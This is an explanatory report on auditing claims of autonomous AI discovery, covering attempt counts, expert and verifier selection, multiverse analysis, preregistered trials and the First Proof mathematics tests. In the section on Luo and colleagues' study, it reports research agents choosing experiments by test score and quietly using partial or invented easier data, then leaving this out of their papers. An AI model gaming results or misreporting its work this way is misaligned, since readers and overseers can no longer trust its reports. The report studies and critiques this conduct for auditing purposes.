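| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | |

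OpenAI could truthfully announce that its model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős for $47, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. In the benchmark run alone, the cost per solved conjecture was about $10,000.

Repeating the attempts also shows which successes were lucky. GPT-6 Astra disproved #74 every time, so someone else with the same model could probably disprove it too. It proved #548 in only one of three attempts, which a reader couldn't tell from the proof alone. The attempts differed in budget and set-up, so these fractions are rough.

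Pooling results from several systems also raises the count. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round of First Proof, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, but from 39 submissions by four systems, so no single system necessarily solved seven. The total also depends on whether one counts problems or formal statements of them. Another team's proof-search agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Those nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which the agent unambiguously resolved.

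### Selection by a verifier and by an expert

When a system produces many outputs, someone or something has to choose which one to report. If an automatic verifier chooses under rules fixed before the run, the selection is part of the system's work, although the people who wrote the verifier may have put information into it. An expert who picks one of N outputs can supply up to log₂(N) bits of information. Picking the only good oven schedule out of 64, for example, can supply six bits. If half of the 64 are good, a random choice succeeds half the time, so the expert supplies at most one bit.

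An auditor can measure this by having the system rank its outputs before anyone sees them. From each batch, the auditor takes the system's first choice, the choice of an expert who hasn't seen the ranking, and a random output. Someone who doesn't know which is which then tests all three. Here are two invented sets of results for the varnish company's agent, each from 100 batches of 64 schedules.

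| Who or what chose the schedule | Working schedules if the agent recognises its good ideas | Working schedules if only the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 61 | 12 |
| The expert | 66 | 66 |
| A random draw | 9 | 9 |

With the figures in the middle column, the company can say that its agent found working schedules, because the expert's choices were hardly better than the agent's. The figures in the right column support only the claim that the agent proposed schedules, a few of which worked, because the expert raised the success rate from 12 to 66 per cent, a gain of about 2.5 bits. The expert in this test should be as skilled as the person who made the original selection and have the same amount of time.

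### Google DeepMind's run over 700 Erdős problems

Few teams have published their counts as fully as Feng, Trinh and colleagues did in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). In December 2025 they gave Aletheia all 700 problems then marked "open" on Bloom's website.

| Stage | Who or what decided | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | Bloom's website | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia put forward as possibly correct | Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
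| Answers that people could clearly grade | Mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | Mathematicians | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | Mathematicians | 13 |
| Answers not found in earlier literature | Mathematicians, including outside experts | 4 |

Aletheia's success rate was 63 out of 200 (31.5 per cent), 13 out of 700 (1.9 per cent) or 4 out of 700 (0.6 per cent), depending on the stage counted. The 63 include 50 answers that were valid but beside the point, often because the wording of a problem allowed a trivial solution that Erdős hadn't intended. Jiang and colleagues warn that 13 out of 700 isn't a rate of successful proof. The 13 include old solutions that Aletheia found in the literature as well as new ones, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open.

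The number of new solutions kept falling. It was once nine, and an earlier version of the paper gave five. Every reduction came from checking the literature, not from finding a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, so an auditor should record the date of any such count.

People did more of the selecting than Aletheia did. Its verifier cut 700 answers to 212, which was worth at most 1.7 bits, and less if it discarded any correct ones. Mathematicians then picked the 13 out of those 212, which was worth about four bits for each. They didn't supply the proofs, however. Aletheia can fairly be credited with finding four new answers, but without the mathematicians it would have reported all 212 and could not have identified those four.

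The verifier had done much better on easier problems. Feng and colleagues' main paper on Aletheia reports that, on a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned answers to fewer than 60 per cent of the questions, and more than 82 per cent of those answers were correct. On open problems, which are harder, far more of the proposed answers are wrong, so even a verifier that accepts only a small share of wrong answers can pass more wrong answers than right ones. An auditor should therefore test a verifier on problems as hard as those in the claim.

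One of the four solutions also involved more than one attempt. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem #1051 but couldn't agree, because one of them thought an important step lacked rigour. Feng and colleagues therefore printed the answer from another run, which they had made for an ablation on problems where Aletheia had already succeeded. They disclosed the substitution and published both answers. Without the disclosure, readers would have assumed that the printed proof came from the original run.

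Feng and colleagues don't exaggerate their results. They write that none of the four solutions amounts to a research paper, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They published the full figures on Tao's advice.

### The papers people picked for The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built The AI Scientist to carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. With the organisers' consent, its developers submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as planned.

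*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) calls the submissions "fully automated manuscripts". This is accurate for the text, which nobody edited, but people chose which papers to submit. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain that they "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". They chose the final three based on whether the idea fitted the workshop's topic, the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right.

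Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. This is a good defence of the claim that the system wrote a paper that could pass review, but it doesn't support any claim about how often the system does so. That depends on how many ideas, experiments and drafts people discarded. Picking three manuscripts out of six would suggest a much higher success rate than picking three out of 600.

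The criterion about code probably removed many failures. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested an earlier version of the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Coding errors stopped five of its twelve experiments, and some of the others gave misleading results. One experiment meant to save energy used more computing instead. The system also labelled several established ideas as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of training on a few examples at a time. The version that wrote the workshop papers searches through many more experiments and may fail less often, but Yamada and colleagues still list incorrect implementations among its common faults.

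Beel and colleagues had expected to give the system only a prompt, but it needed a template with a working experiment, code for plotting the results and some seed ideas. They supplied two ideas, and the system produced ten more on the same theme. The later version doesn't need a template, and for the workshop it started from a description of the broad topic. The two versions share a name but therefore support different claims about who chose the research question.

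Even the success at the workshop is hard to interpret. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, so three typical papers would have had a 97 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, and on average about two would have got in. Only one of these three did, which is slightly worse, but three papers are too few to show whether they were weaker than typical submissions.

In a better trial, the Automated Reviewer, a part of The AI Scientist that scores papers, would rank every manuscript from a run. The developers would then send the same reviewers its top three, three chosen by people and three drawn at random. The Automated Reviewer might not choose well. On papers from after its model's training cutoff, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yamada and colleagues note that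 human reviewers agree with one another about as well.

### When the system selects its own best result

Automatic selection keeps people out of the choice, but it can make a result look better than it is. Machine-learning researchers usually train a program on one part of their data (the training set), compare versions on a second (the validation set), and use a third (the test set) once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version works. If they choose the version by its test score, that score becomes too high. Suppose 20 programs all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent. On a test set of 1,000 examples, their scores will vary by chance, and the highest score will average nearly 73 per cent.

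*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for this fault in two systems that write research papers, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Both run many experiments and use a scoring rule to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have seen in training, in which a program must work out a hidden rule about rows of coloured shapes.

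Luo and colleagues ran 20 projects and took from the logs of each five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a copy of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A scoring rule that ignored the test set would choose the same experiment from both versions. They ran each system's scoring rule ten times on every set, which made 200 choices per condition.

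| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems chose partly by test score, but The AI Scientist did so much more. With the reversed scores, it chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time. A careful researcher would suspect a mistake in an experiment that did badly in training and very well on the test. But the reversed sets are artificial, so they don't establish how much choosing by test score inflates the results in ordinary papers, where good validation and test scores usually go together.

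The systems' developers had given the scoring rule access to the test scores. That choice carries no information about the hidden rule of coloured shapes, so it isn't designer smuggling, and the system still gets credit for the selection. But it weakens the evidence that the reported method works.

Luo and colleagues found other undisclosed choices in the logs. In one trial they deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the examples, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80 or 70 per cent respectively. The AI Scientist reported between 97 and 100 per cent in four of its 20 runs. It hadn't looked at the test answers, but in some runs it had used only part of the data or made up an easier data set, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this.

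They then tested whether a language model could detect such problems as an auditor. For each of four faults, it judged 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. When it read only the finished paper, it was right about selective reporting 53.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 70 per cent of the time. The share of selectively reported projects it caught rose from 32 to 67 per cent, while its false alarm rate hardly changed, rising from 25 to 27 per cent. Across all four faults, accuracy rose from 51 to 74 per cent.

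This is strong evidence that auditors need the logs, but 70 per cent accuracy isn't enough for a verdict. If 10 of every 100 real projects reported selectively, then at these rates the auditor would correctly flag about seven of them and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 90, so nearly four in five of its flags would be false alarms. A person should therefore read the logs of every flagged project, and of some that the model passed.

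One team's logs don't include attempts that other teams made and never reported. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository for preregistering all AI-generated hypotheses, which would record the failures too.

### Forking paths

An honest researcher who runs a single analysis can have the same problem as someone who runs twenty. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explained why in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). They imagine a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions are about health care or the military. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm the theory, and the researcher would have run only one test.

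The 5 per cent chance of a false positive is correct only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If the data influenced the choice of test, the calculation has to include the tests the researcher would have run on other data.

Suppose the varnish company tries an additive that does nothing. Its engineer tests the additive on five brands of varnish, plots the results, and runs a significance test only on the brand where the additive seems to work best. The chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, because she would have tested whichever brand looked best. She thinks it is 5 per cent because she ran only one test. She hasn't tried anything repeatedly or thrown away a result, so even a perfect count of her attempts would be one.

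The developers of a discovery system make many choices after seeing early output, such as changing the permitted operations, cleaning the data differently or rewriting the prompt. Each change has a sensible reason, and they may run only the last version to the end. If the early output had been different, they would have found equally sensible reasons for a different version. The dates in the contribution record show which changes they made after seeing output.

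A late decision is more worrying when no earlier rule required it and it improves the result. Neither was true of a late correction to the trial of 68 Erdős conjectures. During the trial, OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, and the software counted only about half of the model's real cost. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the cost of every attempt and removed the disproof of #1 from the benchmark score, which lowered it. The disproof had cost $405, and they had already set a limit of $300.

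### Running every reasonable version

If several choices were reasonable, an auditor can try every combination of them in a multiverse analysis and report all the results. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel named the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks below each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices go with large effects.

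In *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson tested a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people by running 1,728 reasonable analyses of the data. Most of the estimated effects were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

Independent analysts differ just as much when nobody tells them which choices to try. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams estimated that the odds of a red card for these players were between 0.89 and 2.93 times the odds for players with light skin, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The analysts had no result to defend, so the spread came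 from ordinary differences in judgement. Anyone who had commissioned only one team would not have seen that other teams got different results from the same data.

AI agents could make such studies much easier to run, since an auditor can have fifty of them analyze the same data in an afternoon. But their choices can depend on trivial details. Luo and colleagues offered Agent Laboratory two equally good measures of accuracy. When they listed one of them first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When they listed the other first, it reported both in 17 of 20. An auditor who uses agents should therefore vary the order and wording of the instructions, and use models from several companies. Even then, agreement between the agents would be weak evidence, because the models in Bisht and colleagues' test produced such similar hypotheses.

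The same method can test whether a discovery system still finds the answer. The varnish company's original program found a formula for drying time. Suppose four of its design choices each had three reasonable options.

| Choice | Published option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | The engineer's three | Ten that varnish chemists pick; all twenty |
| Operations | Products and powers | The same with addition; the same with logarithms |
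| Scoring rule | Average error on new batches | Average error with a penalty for long formulas; largest error on any new batch |
| Batches | All 300 | Without those from a faulty sensor; without the most extreme 5 per cent |

These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions of the program. Before running them, the auditor has to define success. For instance, a version could count as successful if it returns the published formula, or an equivalent one, in at least five out of ten runs.

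If 70 versions succeed, the discovery hardly depends on the engineer's choices, which supports the company's claim. The auditor should still check what the 11 failures have in common. If nine of them are the versions that combine all twenty columns with logarithms, the search was probably too large for its time limit.

If only the published version succeeds, people supplied a large part of the answer, up to log₂(81) or about 6.3 bits, by choosing that version. The company should say that its program found the formula in one particular set-up out of 81, no matter how the engineer arrived at that set-up.

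Results in between can be just as informative. Suppose the 27 versions that use the engineer's three columns succeed and all the others fail. Then the other three choices made no difference, and deleting the seventeen columns was the decisive human contribution.

A multiverse can also reveal a weakness that ordinary ablations miss. An auditor who changes one choice at a time tests only eight alternatives to the published version. If all eight succeeded, the program would look robust, even if the 72 versions that differ in two or more choices all failed and it worked in only 9 of 81 versions.

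The main drawback is the cost. Running each of the 81 versions ten times at $300 a run would cost $243,000. A random sample of 20 versions is much cheaper and usually enough to tell a robust result from a fragile one. If 70 of the 81 versions work, a sample of 20 will nearly always contain at least 14 that do, whereas if only the published version works, it will contain at most one.

### Who decides which options are reasonable

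Whoever writes the list of options can easily choose it to get the desired result. In the varnish example, suppose only the versions with the engineer's three columns succeed, which makes 27 out of 81. A defender of the company could replace the options for columns with "the engineer's three", "the same three and the age of the brush" and "the same three and the time of day". If the program can ignore one useless column, all 81 versions now succeed. A critic could lower the proportion of successes by adding scoring rules that no competent engineer would use.

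Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad made a related criticism in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021). They argued that options belong in the same multiverse only if they are equally good ways of answering the same question, or if nobody can tell which is better. An option that is clearly worse, or that answers a different question, adds misleading results and can hide a real effect. For the varnish company, leaving out batches from a sensor that everyone knows was faulty is clearly better than keeping them, so the versions that keep them should probably not count against the program.

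For the same reason, 70 out of 81 doesn't mean the discovery has an 86 per cent probability of being sound. The versions overlap heavily and aren't a random sample of all possible designs.

An auditor can make the list harder to manipulate. Before anyone runs the program, people who know the subject but not the result can nominate options, and the company and its critics can each add some, with reasons. The list should also include every option that the contribution record shows the developers tried or considered, because they evidently thought those options reasonable at the time. The auditor should publish the result of each version as well as the total, so that a reader who thinks ten columns is an unreasonable option can cross out the 27 versions that use it and count the rest.

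## Running a preregistered trial of the system

An audit of a finished discovery relies on whatever records people kept, and these often don't settle who found the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. An auditor can check the mathematics in the other 362, but can't tell whether somebody suggested a method to the model.

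Even with complete files, it may be impossible to rerun the system under the original conditions once a result is public, because later models may have been exposed to it and the company may have withdrawn the model that produced it. Anyone reading the old prompts will also judge them with hindsight.

In a fresh trial, people fix the rules beforehand, give the system new problems, and keep every record. Jiang and colleagues distinguish rebuilding a finished formal proof from rerunning the process that produced it, and a trial reruns the process on new problems. It can establish whether the system does this kind of work without help, but not whether it did so in the original case, which is a question for an audit. Still, if the system solves many new problems alone, the old claim becomes much easier to believe, and if it solves none, the old success probably needed either help or luck.

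The people running the trial should preregister its rules by recording the question, method, stopping rule and success criterion, with a date, before anyone knows the results.

### A template for the plan

Suppose the varnish company now claims that its agent can find working schedules for drying ovens in general, without ideas from people, and more often than ordinary search software. A plan to test this claim needs ten entries.

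| Item | What to fix in advance | In the varnish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy claim | The stage of the work, what the system receives and what help it does not get | Given a simulator, the permitted settings and a target drying time, the agent finds a working schedule with no human suggestions |
| Problems | Where they come from, who draws them and how | Eleven outside factories submit 20 problems each, and the next national lottery result picks 20 of the 220 |
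| Frozen system | The model, settings, harness, tools and prompts, with a hash of every file | The company registers the hashes before the factories send anything |
| Human actions | A short list of what staff may do | Staff may start a run and restore a lost power supply or network connection |
| Budget and stopping rule | Time, money and attempts per problem, and when the trial ends | One attempt per problem, with up to 24 hours and $300; the trial ends after 20 problems |
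| Comparison arms | What each arm has and lacks | A standard search script with the same simulator and computing; the agent with an engineer who may steer it freely |
| Success criterion | What counts as a solution, and how many solutions would support the claim | The schedule dries three test panels in a real oven within the target time; the agent must solve at least 7 of 20 |
| Judges | Who they are and what they cannot see | A technician who receives numbered panels and doesn't know which arm produced each schedule |
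| Publication | Which files, and by what date | Every run, including crashes, within 30 days, whatever the result |
| Deviations | Who rules on them, and when | An outside referee rules on each one before seeing any results, and the report gives the score with and without the affected problems |

If the factories send their problems before the company freezes the agent, an engineer can read the problems and add a helpful sentence to the prompt. If the company chooses the 20 problems, it will tend to choose ones that suit the agent, perhaps without meaning to.

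A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one comma in a prompt changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different file with the same hash. The company can therefore publish the hashes on the first day, keep its prompts private during the trial, and release the files afterwards so that anyone can check them against the hashes. The hashes must go in a public register, because otherwise the company could hash two different plans and reveal only the one that fitted the results. Outsiders can't hash a model that runs on a company's own servers, so an independent examiner has to confirm that the copy in use matches the registered one.

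In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to sample problems. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and used language models to remove any that the preprints did not pose as open, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that a paper with many conjectures counted no more than a paper with one. Over three rounds, GPT models proposed a proof or a counterexample for 125 of the 200.

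No expert checked those 125 answers, and some would be hard to score. One proposed counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element. It may refute the conjecture as written, but the mathematicians who posed the conjecture almost certainly meant to exclude it. A trial can deal with this by asking whoever submits a problem to explain what they mean by a solution in a sealed note that the judges open afterwards.

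Jenne and colleagues also changed their procedure as they went. They turned off web search after the first round because many answers read like literature reviews, and they added the third round because the unsuccessful attempts in the second looked promising. Both changes were sensible, and they reported them. In a preregistered trial, these changes would be deviations, and the main result would be the 82 answers from the first round.

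The stopping rule prevents what statisticians call optional stopping. A researcher who tests for significance at the 5 per cent level after every batch of data, and stops at the first significant result, has several chances of getting a false positive. With five equally spaced tests, the overall chance of a false positive rises to about 14 per cent. Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, quotes the classic result that a researcher who keeps testing is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect.

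### What seven successes in twenty would show

The search script is cheap, so the company runs it on the 200 problems that the lottery didn't pick. It solves 20 of them, or 10 per cent. If the agent were no better than the script, its chance of solving exactly k of its 20 problems would be

C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of 20. For k = 7 this is 77,520 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9¹³, or about 0.0020. Adding the chances for 8, 9 and so on up to 20 brings the total to about 0.0024, or roughly 1 in 420. Six or more successes would have a probability of 0.011, so seven is the lowest threshold that keeps the risk of a false alarm under 1 per cent. Some problems will be much harder than others, but this doesn't upset the calculation, because the lottery picked them at random from the same pool.

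The calculation treats the script's 10 per cent success rate as exact. With 20 problems solved out of 200, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15 per cent, but the probability of seven or more successes would still be only about 0.022. A smaller comparison arm would have been a serious weakness. If the company had run the script on only 20 problems and it had solved two, the two arms would have nine successes between them, and the agent would get at least seven of those about 6 per cent of the time even if there were no real difference between the arms.

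The company should also work out beforehand how likely a good agent is to pass.

| Agent's true success rate | Chance of solving at least 7 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 94% |

An agent twice as good as the script would therefore fail this trial nine times out of ten. If the company expects a rate of about 20 per cent, it needs far more than 20 problems.

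Seven successes would be strong evidence that this agent, with this budget, solves more of these factories' problems than the script does, without anyone suggesting anything to it along the way. The size of the advantage would remain uncertain, since a system that solves 7 of 20 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 59 per cent. The 0.0024 is the chance of seven or more successes if the agent is no better than the script, not the chance that the agent is no better. It also assumes that the successes are independent. If all seven came from one factory whose ovens share a fault, the agent may have found one solution and applied it seven times.

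The result also would not separate the model's contribution from that of the people who built the agent. If an engineer had written "consider letting the oven cool" into the standing prompt, that idea would go into every run, and the hash would show only that the prompt had not changed. An arm that runs the model in a plain harness would test for this. The arm with the engineer measures how much a person still adds. If the agent solves 7 problems alone and 15 with her help, the company can claim some autonomy but should be careful about crediting the agent with the best results.

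### The evidence that preregistration works

Medicine has the longest experience with preregistration. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 (8 per cent) did.

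Other changes between the two periods could explain some of the drop. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add anything. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. Before registration, researchers could have presented that measure as the one they had cared about all along.

A registered report goes further than preregistration. The researchers send a journal their question and methods before collecting any data, referees review the plan, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This removes the journal's preference for positive results as well as the researchers' freedom to choose an outcome. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered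 reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers drawn at random. Researchers confirmed each paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose to repeat a study because they doubt it. But even among the reports that tested new ideas, only half confirmed their first hypothesis.

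Preregistration without that review has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice* (2023), Olmo van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results about as often and their effects were no smaller.

One likely reason is that researchers depart from their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Only two followed the plan exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Most deviations concerned sample sizes, the exclusion of data or the statistical analysis. In medicine, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered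 plans for the COMPare project, and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction. On average, researchers had added more than five new outcomes per trial without disclosing the change. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

A registered plan therefore does little good unless somebody compares it with the finished report. Whoever runs an AI trial should name that person in advance and pay them, because the work is dull.

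### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists often can't preregister every detail, because they have to learn how a detector behaves before they can correct for its faults. Many use blind analysis instead, hiding the result from themselves until they have decided how to analyse the data.

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast the magnetic axis of a particle called the muon wobbles in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's main clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret. For years the physicists could study their data and argue about corrections without knowing whether a correction moved the answer towards the theoretical prediction. They agreed to reveal the clock rate in 2021, once the analysis was complete, and had to accept whatever number came out.

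LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, blinded its scientists in a different way, by letting a few people secretly add fake signals. In September 2010 the detectors recorded what looked like two objects merging, and the collaboration spent six months analysing it and drafting a paper before learning that the signal was one of the fakes. The exercise showed that the team could find such a signal, and how its members would behave when they thought they had a real one.

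Both methods suit a trial of an AI system. The people who write the scoring software can develop it on outputs with shuffled arm labels, so that they can't see which choices favour the agent. The organisers can also slip a few human solutions and some deliberately flawed ones into the outputs. If the judges pass the flawed ones, their verdicts on the agent deserve little trust.

### Can anyone plan a discovery?

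Many scientists object to preregistration because discovery is exploratory. Nobody planned to find pulsars, and a researcher who had promised to follow a fixed protocol might have ignored the odd signal that revealed them. These scientists argue that a trial requiring hypotheses to be registered in advance would rule out the surprises that make a discovery system worth having.

But the trial fixes only the procedure. The plan for the varnish agent does not mention cooling or any other idea. During its 24 hours, the agent may drop a theory, chase an anomaly, or change direction any number of times. The people around it may not improvise, because the trial has to exclude their contributions. The company can explore in the ordinary way before and after the trial.

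The objection is stronger for very rare discoveries. A system that solves 1 per cent of the problems it meets has an 82 per cent chance of solving none out of 20, so a trial of this size would reveal almost nothing about it. An evaluator also can't assemble 20 problems comparable to whether non-sofic groups exist. The evaluator can test the system on easier problems instead, but then has to justify drawing conclusions about the hard one from those results.

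Other critics doubt that preregistration improves scientific inference at all. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that it doesn't fix the underlying problem of vague theories. If a theory is precise enough to imply one particular prediction, it doesn't matter when the prediction was written down, and if the theory is vague, registering a guess won't improve it. This is a fair warning about theories in psychology, but it applies less to an autonomy claim, which is mostly about what people did and how often the system succeeded. Whatever the theory, the choice of which runs to count can change the answer. The critics are right, however, that a registered plan can still be a bad one, and hashing the plan won't fix a comparison arm that is too weak.

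Mayo, who favours preregistration, adds that searching through data is sometimes harmless. When the police compare DNA from a crime with a whole database and find one match, the size of the search doesn't discredit the match, because they know that somebody left the DNA and that the test is reliable. Similarly, failed attempts don't make a machine-checked proof less correct. Preregistration becomes necessary when a company claims that its system can prove such theorems by itself.

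### Proposals in machine learning

Researchers have tried preregistration in machine learning on a small scale. A workshop at NeurIPS 2020, a major machine-learning conference, reviewed papers that proposed experiments but contained no results. Researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and reported the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Jake Hofman and colleagues, 2023) presents a short template for studies that train a model to make predictions, and describes a trial of the template with researchers. The template is meant to stop people from accidentally reusing test data and from making choices after seeing the scores.

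Keeping part of a competition's test data hidden until the end can protect the score, but it can't stop a person from feeding ideas to an entrant's system, which will score just as high. Some researchers still think hidden test data gives the field enough protection. When Mayo spoke on the subject, the philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that public leaderboards still let entrants adjust their programs to the test, while the computer scientist Ben Recht seemed unworried because he doesn't see the problem much in practice.

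### First Proof

The closest thing to a trial of autonomy so far is First Proof, a series of tests in research mathematics. For the first test, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions that had come up in their own work. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. The mathematicians published the questions on 5 February, posted encrypted answers, and released the readable answers on 13 February. Posting the answers encrypted hid them from the entrants but showed that the mathematicians had them from the start.

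Keeping the answers secret was difficult. The organisers had tried about twenty questions on commercial models. They opted out of training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for thirty. Two of the ten questions had also leaked earlier. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed, and that an archived copy of one author's website contained a sketch for the first. The models the organisers tested solved the ninth but couldn't complete the sketch.

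The rules said that a system should not rely on people for any mathematical idea, or for help isolating the core of a problem. Nobody enforced them, and entrants read them differently. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its researchers ran a model still in training, sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. After withdrawing a sixth answer, OpenAI thought that at least five of the ten were probably correct, and admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The blog host who introduced *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by Kolda, one of the organisers, objected that such help was strictly against the rules.

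Google DeepMind's entry was much stricter. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, pasted the ten questions into Aletheia unchanged, ran its answers through a checking prompt written in advance, and never replied to Aletheia. They e-mailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline to show that they hadn't seen the official answers. They reported six solutions, although two of the seven experts who read one of them thought it was incomplete.

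Even here, Feng and colleagues used their own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each problem from the outputs of two versions of Aletheia. By their assessment, one version solved four problems and the other five, and choosing between them raised the score to six. They also pointed out that the rules left open whether a result is still autonomous if the system improves its proof after a reviewer asks it to clarify a step. They thought it could be, provided that the transcript is public and the reviewer's question contained no mathematics, but noted that only an expert would know which step to ask about. In the template, such a question is a deviation unless the list of permitted actions includes it.

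Some amateurs disclosed more than the companies did. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) reproduces excerpts from two days of messages between a man named Joe, two copies of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, with notes on where the strategy changed. Readers can see what Joe typed in these excerpts, whereas OpenAI's summary doesn't show what its staff typed. But readers of a published dialogue still have to work out how much each message helped. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, raised this problem with Howlett, asking "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

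For the second batch, the organisers avoided that question by running everything themselves. They accepted only systems built on public models and limited each system's single attempt to 24 hours (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested candidate problems in advance only through a service that kept no data. About thirty specialists graded the answers, which were labelled with animal names instead of the systems' names. The organisers reported that one system lost an answer to a technical fault, and that the developers of another said errors had corrupted some of its runs. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

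The contributors of the problems also preregistered short statements about how they had found their proofs and how hard the work had been. Richard Schwartz, who had solved a famous problem about paper Möbius bands, set a variant of it. He wrote beforehand that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise his published paper and translate its argument, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his paper, and two of them reused his labels without citing the paper. Had he written his statement afterwards, it might have looked like a grudging attempt to explain away a success. Such statements can give away the answer, so organisers must keep them from the systems until the runs end.

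The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems and deducted marks for wrong answers, so a system did better to give no answer when it had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores.

| System | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness that calls several models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with one prompt per problem | 7 |
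| MerLean, an academic harness | 4 |
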